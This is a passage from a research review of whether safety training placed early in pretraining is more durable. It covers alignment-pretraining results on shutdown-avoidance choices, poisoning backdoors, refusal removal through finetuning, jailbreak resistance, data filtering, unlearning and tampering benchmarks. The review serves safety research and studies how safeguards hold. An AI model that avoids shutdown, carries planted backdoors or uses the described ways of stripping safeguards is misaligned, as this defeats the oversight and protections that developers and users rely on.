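Other experiments find that late data works better than early data, or at least nearly as well. *Alignment Pretraining* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data that included millions of documents written for the study, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes decision and makes the right choice. It then tested the models on scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. The base model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time when the documents were spread throughout training, compared with 45% for the standard base model.

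They also tried adding the documents only in midtraining (the last 9% of base-model training) or only in a final stretch of about 1%. The late versions used around 500 million tokens, about a tenth as many as the full version. Even so, the later the documents were added, the more they changed the base model.

Post-training reversed that order. After identical post-training, the model that saw the documents throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, and the model that saw them only in the last 1% did so 15.2% of the time. This gap is small, each figure comes from a single pretraining run, and the first model used ten times as much data. The standard model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time after post-training, even when prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest. Most of the benefit therefore survived post-training, whether the documents appeared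 throughout pretraining or only at the end. The paper also reports that the effect survives further harmless tampering.

The researchers ran the same experiment with documents about AI systems behaving badly. Spreading these documents throughout training raised the base model's misalignment from 45% to 51%, but after post-training this model was less misaligned than the standard one. Adding the documents late produced an increase that survived post-training. One explanation the researchers suggest is that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to target. These results are evidence against a general rule that early traits last longer.

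Late data can also fade quickly. In Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, the trait was compassion towards animals, chosen partly because standard safety training hardly touches it. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 2,500 synthetic reports that linked AI assistants with concern for animals, and another copy on questions with compassionate answers. They then trained both on unrelated instructions and tested them on 26 questions about animal welfare:

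| Unrelated examples since then | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

A 36-point lead was gone after 5,000 examples. Both copies then improved a little with more unrelated training, so the test probably measures skill at answering questions as well as compassion. The documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers, so a large amount of data wasn't enough to make the trait last.

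Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that this conflicts with the persistence reported in *Alignment Pretraining*, and suggest that the order of training may be one reason. Their model had already been through post-training before it was trained on the documents. In *Alignment Pretraining* the documents came before post-training, even in the version that introduced them latest. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also used LoRA and a much smaller dataset. Their compassion experiment shows that a trait taught late can disappear, but no version of it put the documents into pretraining, so it doesn't show that the trait would have survived if taught early.

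### The same data, early or late

Minder and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison of teaching safety at different times. They wrote a constitution, a statement of the values an assistant should have, and used another model to write short first-person comments on web documents based on it. They added these comments, which average 53 tokens, to about 10% of the documents. Half of the selected text was harmful and half was harmless. They wanted the model to learn the character of a particular assistant alongside everything else.

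The main models had 3 billion parameters and were pretrained on 500 billion tokens. One trained on the comments throughout pretraining. Another trained on ordinary text until the final phase, when it went through the commented documents again, this time with the comments included. In that phase it trained only on predicting the comments, so both models learned from the same set of tokens. A third model trained on the comments at both stages. All of them had the same post-training.

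Starting early was clearly better for teaching values. The model with comments throughout followed the constitution more closely than the late one, and chose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas that its training had not covered. Its lead on the dilemmas was 19 percentage points, compared with only about 4 points in a smaller pair of models with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. If that trend holds, small experiments understate the advantage of starting early, though two model sizes are weak evidence for a trend.

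The late comments did as well or better at building resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusals. Minder and colleagues suspect that recent exposure to the comments strengthens the refusals learned in post-training.

They then finetuned the post-trained models on 60,000 chemistry examples, following Feng and colleagues. Scores for values fell in every model, but the models with early comments still scored higher than the others. Refusals declined much more, with the models complying with about 2% of direct harmful requests before this finetuning and 20% to 60% afterward, depending on the model. Early comments did not clearly reduce this increase.

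A model can stay ahead of another without forgetting more slowly. If one falls from 80 to 60 and the other from 65 to 45, the first is still ahead, but both have lost 20 points. The fourth premise, that early traits are harder to remove, is about how much a model loses. A developer might care more about the final level, and the models taught early did finish with better results on values.

For every model, mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data brought compliance back to about 2% and restored most of the lost values. Qi and colleagues had less success when they mixed refusals into the Alpaca dataset. Both approaches require the person doing the finetuning to have safety data and choose to use it.

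The early values also depended on post-training, showing up in the moral dilemmas only when the post-training answers were written in the same character as the comments. With standard answers from existing datasets, the early model gained little. But some of what it learned in pretraining carried over without matching post-training examples. When Minder and colleagues removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, the early model still cited that article about a fifth as often as it otherwise would, while a model trained without the comments never cited it.

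These results seem to contradict those of Maini and colleagues, whose safety-pretrained models kept most of their refusals through harmless finetuning. However, the studies differed in their pretraining data, finetuning data and safety tests. Maini and colleagues used about 100 billion tokens of rewritten text along with full dialogues ending in refusals, while the comments came to 2.7 billion tokens and expressed values without demonstrating refusals. If a model falls back on its pretraining, the comments would give it mostly opinions to fall back on rather than refusals.

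Minder and colleagues also tested SafeLM, the model that Maini and colleagues released. It resisted jailbreaks better than their own small models, but it refused 33.2% of harmless requests, compared with 13.6% to 17.2% for theirs. When they gave SafeLM's base model their own post-training, it refused fewer harmless requests and gave in to more jailbreaks. Some of SafeLM's robustness may therefore come from its post-training and from a general readiness to refuse. (Maini and colleagues found no such cost in their own test of harmless requests.)

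### The pull of the pretraining data

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory to support the idea that models fall back on pretraining, a tendency it calls *elasticity*. The paper treats a language model as a program for compressing text, which is reasonable because a model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits. A model with limited capacity has to divide it among its datasets, and compresses the larger ones better.

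Their main theorem covers a large dataset (pretraining), a small one (alignment) and a much smaller third one that disturbs the model (finetuning). As the third dataset grows, the fit to each of the others changes at a rate inversely proportional to its size:

change in fit ∝ 1 / size of the dataset

If a model is pretrained on a trillion tokens and aligned on a billion, its fit to the alignment data changes about 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one.

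In their experiments, performance on the alignment data dropped quickly under further finetuning, then levelled off as the model approached its pretrained behaviour. More thoroughly aligned models reverted faster, and the effect was stronger in larger models and after more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to individual training examples and reports that some cause much more of this reversion than others.

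The elasticity theorem doesn't directly support teaching safety early, though people sometimes cite it as a reason to. It describes a model trained on all three datasets combined and doesn't account for their order. Making the safety data a hundred times larger would change the result of the formula, and pretraining is the natural place for that much data. Elasticity is therefore an argument about quantity, which fits the strong results of Maini and colleagues but can't explain the fixed-budget results of Feng and colleagues or the comparison by Minder and colleagues, in which only the timing changed.

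### Unwanted behaviour and clean training

If traits learned early last longer, that should be as true of bad traits as of good ones. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied hidden behaviours that an attacker might plant in a model through its training data. Its timing experiments used a harmless stand-in behaviour, in which the model switches from English to German when it sees a certain phrase.

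A 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model learned the behaviour equally well whether it was introduced about 25%, 50% or 99% of the way through pretraining, with the same learning rate each time. There was no early period when the model learned it especially easily, whereas blurred images harmed the image classifiers most at a particular stage of training.

Further training on clean data weakened the behaviour slowly. The decline was roughly logarithmic, meaning the model loses about as much of the behaviour between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. The speed also depended on how the planted examples had been mixed with clean ones, even though the behaviour was almost perfectly reliable in every case when clean training began. In one case the behaviour faded faster at first than in another but was stronger later. Souly and colleagues had only three such cases and decline to draw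 a general rule from them.

The fourth premise still needs a comparison of how fast the behaviour fades when planted at 25% and at 99%, given the same amount of clean training afterwards. Souly and colleagues tested how easily the model learned the behaviour at each point, but not how long it lasted. In their experiments, the planted behaviour didn't survive post-training. They point out that other researchers saw hidden behaviours survive post-training in larger models, although those behaviours had been added after pretraining.

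### Four possible explanations

The amount of data explains some of these results, but not those in which researchers held it fixed. The compassion experiment also shows that a trait can fade quickly despite much more data.

Another possible explanation is *interleaving*. Pretraining mixes the data with a great variety of other text, so the model has to learn it without damaging anything else. In post-training the same data arrives in a concentrated block, and the model can fit it by bending features that it needs elsewhere. On this view, early exposure helps because the data is spread out, and timing hardly matters. Replay supports this, since mixing a little general text into post-training made the new skill last longer with no change in timing. Feng and colleagues always spread the early data and concentrated the late data, so their experiments can't separate the effects of timing and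 interleaving. Minder and colleagues mixed their late comments with other text as well, and the early comments still produced more durable values. But the late comments were packed into a much shorter stretch, so the difference could still come from how spread out the data was.

Recency works in the opposite direction. It explains why documents in the last 1% of training changed base models the most, why late comments gave the best resistance to jailbreaks, and why bad examples survived post-training only when they came late. It also fits the finding in *Similar Models Learn Differently* that the last stretch of pretraining was influential. Recency and early exposure may act on different traits. Refusing a particular kind of request looks like a shallow habit that depends on recent training, whereas preferring honesty over helpfulness in an unfamiliar dilemma may depend on how the model represents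 a wide range of situations. That would explain the split in Minder and colleagues' results, though it is a guess based on one set of models.

Basin commitment predicts more specifically that safety data should help most if it arrives before the commitment point. If language models commit as early as Frankle's ResNet-20 did, at 3% of training, then safety data introduced at 20% comes too late to affect the basin. Only the model that started at 0% should have benefited, yet under standard decoding the later starts did at least as well. Language models may commit later than ResNet-20; nobody has measured when they do. But they would have to commit very late to explain the results of *Alignment Pretraining*, in which documents from the last 1% kept most of their effect through post-training.

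Researchers could check some of this without new pretraining, because Minder and colleagues have released their models and intermediate checkpoints. The model with late comments and the one with no comments are identical until the final phase of pretraining, while the model with early comments was trained on different data from the start. If the early model's values are more durable because it is in a different basin, there should be a loss barrier between it and each of the other two, even after aligning their neurons, and little or no barrier between those two. Even a clear barrier would need to be compared with a control pair of networks that differ only in training noise from the first step.

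## Whether safeguards built in pretraining resist deliberate removal

Deliberate removal is the hardest test of the fourth premise, that safety learned early is harder to remove. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can finetune the published weights on anything and nobody can recall the copies. Some safeguards built in pretraining do make such an attack far harder, but the strongest results come from keeping knowledge out of a model, which isn't the same as teaching it early to behave well. The experiments below measured how durable a safeguard is, and none measured a loss barrier.

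### Missing knowledge and learned refusals

A chatbot might fail to help with a weapon because it never learned the relevant facts, or because it learned to refuse. A model that refuses still has the knowledge, so an attacker only needs to train away the refusal, and that change carries over from one request to the next. This is presumably why Qi and colleagues could undo so many refusals with ten harmful examples. Facts carry over much less, since learning how one virus spreads teaches a model little about another. To supply missing facts, the attacker has to find text that covers them and train the model on all of it.

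In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small part of the training data, from propensities, such as a tendency to comply with harmful requests. They suspect that filtering the training data can durably prevent a model from acquiring such knowledge, but not such propensities.

### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

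They tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of them in midtraining. Before training, they removed documents related to biological weapons. Their strict filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178. This removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining ones. A looser version ran the flagged documents through a classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Even when they used the classifier throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

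O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on related but less dangerous biology. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for guessing, so they dropped the 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the strictly filtered one 35.4%. In a harder version that hides the options, the scores were 36.3% and 24.4%, so the filtered model's score was about what guessing would give.

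O'Brien and colleagues then finetuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, which took about 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models substantially resisted this training throughout. They report that filtering made models more than ten times as resistant as safeguards added after training did. Their main comparison was *circuit breaking*, which trains a finished model so that dangerous material disrupts its internal activity.

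Ordinary finetuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. This fits the distinction between missing knowledge and learned behaviour. Circuit breaking probably leaves much of the knowledge in place, so almost any training can bring it back, whereas unrelated articles can't supply facts the filtered models never learned.

Ten thousand steps is still not much protection in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training data would be the bigger obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Their unfiltered model also had fairly little relevant knowledge to begin with. It scored 43.0% on the multiple-choice questions, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a public model of similar size, scores 64.6%.

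Filtering did not protect against prompts that contained the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions whose answers appear in the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the abstract. A filtered model with a search tool could presumably do the same, but so could a person with that tool. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using such text, so it complements filtering. But none of the defenses O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood finetuning combined with supplied text.

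It is also hard to guarantee that a model lacks a piece of knowledge, because it may work it out from the rest of its training data. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using small models and invented drugs. They removed every statement that went from a harmful outcome to its cause, such as "heart failure can be caused by drug B", but kept statements in the other direction. After harmless finetuning, the model still gave a working answer to 43.2% of requests for a way to cause harm. Removing all mention of harmful outcomes brought this close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

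The precision of a data filter affects how much finetuning it takes to undo its protection. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared filters with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a finished model's representation of a topic towards random noise. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, restoring the medical knowledge took 1.5 times as many finetuning tokens as with RMU when the filter removed whole documents, and 13 times as many when it removed individual medical tokens.

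### Filtering only part of training

If the timing of a filter matters, a model that was filtered only early should differ from one that was filtered only late. O'Brien and colleagues trained several variants that come close to this test:

| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Multiple-choice score | Score with options hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Strict | Strict | 35.4% | 24.4% |
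| Strict | With classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% |
| With classifier | With classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% |
| With classifier | Strict | 36.8% | 25.2% |

Before any attack, the filtered models all score within three points of each other. Each had some filter at both stages, so the comparison shows that the exact strength of the filter at each stage matters little. It doesn't show whether one stage matters more than the other.

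The missing variants would take fairly little compute to make. O'Brien and colleagues have released filtered and unfiltered checkpoints from the end of pretraining, so another group could repeat only the midtraining, about 9% of the tokens, using unfiltered data for the filtered checkpoint and filtered data for the unfiltered one. The first model would then have been trained on the dangerous biology only late, and the second only early. The comparison would test the effect of timing only if both models were trained on similar amounts of it.

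### Training a model to be bad at a subject

A filtered model can still pick up some medicine from passages that the filter missed. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, add a second measure, which is to make the model actively worse at medicine while it trains:

1. Rank the documents by medical content, and remove the most medical ones until 20% of all tokens are gone.
2. Pretrain on the rest as usual.
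3. After every 50 ordinary steps, take one step on the most medical of the removed documents, but add the gradient instead of subtracting it. This raises the loss on medical text.

The reversed steps add about 2% to the computation. To measure resistance, Glarou and Jaggi finetune each model on medical papers from PubMed until its loss on other PubMed papers is as low as that of an unfiltered model of the same size. They call this point parity, and compare each model with one that was only filtered:

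resistance = tokens to parity ÷ tokens to parity for the filtered model

| Parameters | Tokens to parity, filtering only | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering and suppression | Resistance from suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million | 3.05 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million | 4.07 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million | 13.53 |
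| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million | 20.36 |

For the largest model, dividing 2.09 million by 0.10 million gives about 21. The published ratio is 20.36 because the filtered model's unrounded figure is closer to 0.103 million.

The trend with size is encouraging, especially as the largest model had a weaker suppression setting than the others. But removal still takes very little finetuning. Each finetuning step uses 40,960 tokens, so the most resistant model lasted about 51 steps and the filtered one two or three. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that every method reached parity within their budget, and that 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the tokens used to pretrain the model.

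Filtering fails within three steps here but resists 10,000 in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because a model can reach parity here without recovering medical knowledge. The filtered model with 521 million parameters had a loss on medical questions 1.37 above the unfiltered model's before finetuning, and 1.54 above it at parity. It had presumably learned how medical papers are written without learning the medicine. The suppressed model's gap fell from 5.33 to 2.32, so at parity it was still further behind than the filtered model. The ratio of 20 therefore compares how long it takes to predict medical text well, and the amount of finetuning needed to restore useful knowledge could be quite different.

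Suppression was much harder to undo when it was done during pretraining. When Glarou and Jaggi applied reversed steps to the finished 521-million-parameter model, using the same documents, resistance was at most 1.06, compared with 13.53 when the steps were part of pretraining. A model's apparent ignorance before an attack is also a poor guide to how hard the suppression is to undo. RMU made the largest model look very ignorant of medicine, but undoing it took only 1.47 times as many tokens as undoing filtering alone.

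Starting early in pretraining didn't help, though. With the number of reversed steps held fixed, resistance was higher when they began 60% of the way through:

| Parameters | Suppression from the start | Suppression from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 3.05 | 3.67 |
| 224 million | 4.07 | 6.78 |
| 521 million | 13.53 | 16.01 |

Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a network early in training hasn't yet separated medicine from other subjects, so early suppression damages features that medicine shares with them. They see signs that starting suppression early becomes more attractive in larger models, partly because it does less harm to biology. But resistance shows little trend with size: the early start had 83%, 60% and 85% of the later start's resistance at the three model sizes.

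Interleaving explains this pattern better than early commitment does. Ordinary training between the reversed steps can repair general damage, so the suppression can go further than in a finished model. The two kinds of training only need to overlap for a while and can start at different times. The advantage of the later start may be another effect of recency.

Glarou and Jaggi list other limits. They pretrained each model only once and used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject. They didn't try every kind of attack, and they can't say whether the trend continues past about one billion parameters.

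### What this says about basins

Filtering can succeed whether or not the model is confined to a basin. A filtered model has to learn new facts, which takes data wherever its weights are. The loss could fall steadily along the straight line from the filtered model to the retrained one, with no barrier, and the attack would still need hundreds of millions of tokens. Refusals can disappear in five training steps, quite possibly also without a barrier. The amount of training needed to remove a safeguard is therefore a poor measure of whether the model has to leave its basin.

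The suppression results are harder to explain by missing knowledge alone, because the suppressed and filtered models lacked the same documents. Something in the suppressed model's weights made it learn medicine more slowly. It may just have started from a worse point, since its loss on PubMed was far higher before finetuning. Or suppression may have changed how it represents medical text, a bit like the image networks that learned to ignore fine detail. Glarou and Jaggi leave the question to future work.

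Neither explanation involves a barrier, and the loss on medical text declined gradually during the attack. If early commitment to a basin were responsible, suppression from the start should also have been the most durable. A researcher could probably check this directly by measuring the barrier between the filtered run and a run with suppression from 60%. If both had the same starting weights and data order, they are in effect siblings, so differences in neuron order should matter little.

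### Refusals under standardised attacks

Developers of safeguards tend to test them against attacks they choose themselves, which makes their claims hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) ran the same nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, and searched for the most effective settings for each. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. Its score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how fully and convincingly a model complies with harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

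Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90, and the defences made little difference. The best defence, TAR, lowered the worst case from 0.88 to 0.76, but the defended model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Size didn't help either in a smaller test, where Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 under an attack that brought the 8-billion-parameter version to 0.83.

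Some defences resisted weak attacks but not strong ones. After Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster, a weakened attack took Qwen3-8B only to 0.07, compared with 0.56 for the undefended model. Against the full-strength attack, every tuned defence they tried still ended at 0.82 or more. A claim that a safeguard is durable therefore means little unless it describes how strong the attempts to remove it were.

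Image networks that left the pretrained basin tended to get worse at their task, whereas these language models lost their refusals but kept most of their general ability. We would expect this if the language models stayed in their basins, though a small loss of ability doesn't prove that they did.

All of these defences came after pretraining, so the benchmark doesn't test the fourth premise, but it does give a baseline for judging refusal taught early. The more recent *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) did no better. It used finetuning to instil safety, and further finetuning on 400 conversations removed it, even when all of them were harmless. The safety finetuning had made the model somewhat resistant to an attack that edits the weights directly, so resistance to one attack is weak evidence of resistance to another.

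Filtering out harmful text doesn't seem to protect refusals much either. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models, one pretrained on ordinary text and one on text filtered for harm. After about 1,200 training steps on harmful examples, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant on average. This result supports the distinction between knowledge and propensities, at least in small models. The experiment doesn't test early refusal training, since filtering removes bad examples without supplying good ones.

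### A safety habit taught in pretraining

Li and colleagues come closest to testing whether a disposition taught early resists attack. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. After each passage of up to about 100 words, they inserted a short label stating whether the passage was safe. The text ended after an unsafe passage, so the model learned to stop there. Their post-training data used the same labels. If the finished model writes something harmful, it should label the text unsafe and stop.

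The comparison model was trained on the labels only in post-training. Both models stayed safe under harmless finetuning. Under adversarial finetuning, the habit learned only in post-training soon disappeared, while the one learned in both pretraining and post-training lasted longer. This is the best evidence that the fourth premise holds under attack. But the more durable model was also trained on far more labels, and no model was trained on them only late in pretraining, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity.

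The result also depended on the developer keeping control of the model. Li and colleagues imagined a company that finetunes the model on a customer's data. The company mixes in a few of its own post-training examples, about 30, and starts each answer with the marker that opens a safety label. These are the attack success rates with and without both precautions:

| Finetuning data | With the precautions | Without them |
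|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0% | 20.75% |
| Harmful | 7.0% | 79.5% |

An attacker who has the weights can skip both precautions, so the right-hand column is the relevant one for open-weight models. But the precautions weren't enough by themselves, since an ordinary model still went above 75% when its own post-training examples were mixed into the harmful finetuning data.

The attack may have stopped the model from using its ability to judge its own words without destroying that ability. The customer's data contained no labels, so the model didn't learn from it to call harmful text safe. If so, the opening marker was enough to bring the habit of judging back. This would resemble how image networks kept relying on a box after finetuning on images without boxes, and would fit the evidence that finetuned models can still recognise harm after they stop refusing. But Li and colleagues removed the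 two precautions together, so the 30 examples may explain much of the result.

None of these results shows that a disposition taught early can withstand an attacker with full control of the weights. The early labels could still have slowed the attack, since 79.5% is a final result and doesn't measure how quickly the model reached it. Researchers could test this by counting the steps each model takes to reach a fixed success rate, with neither precaution in place.
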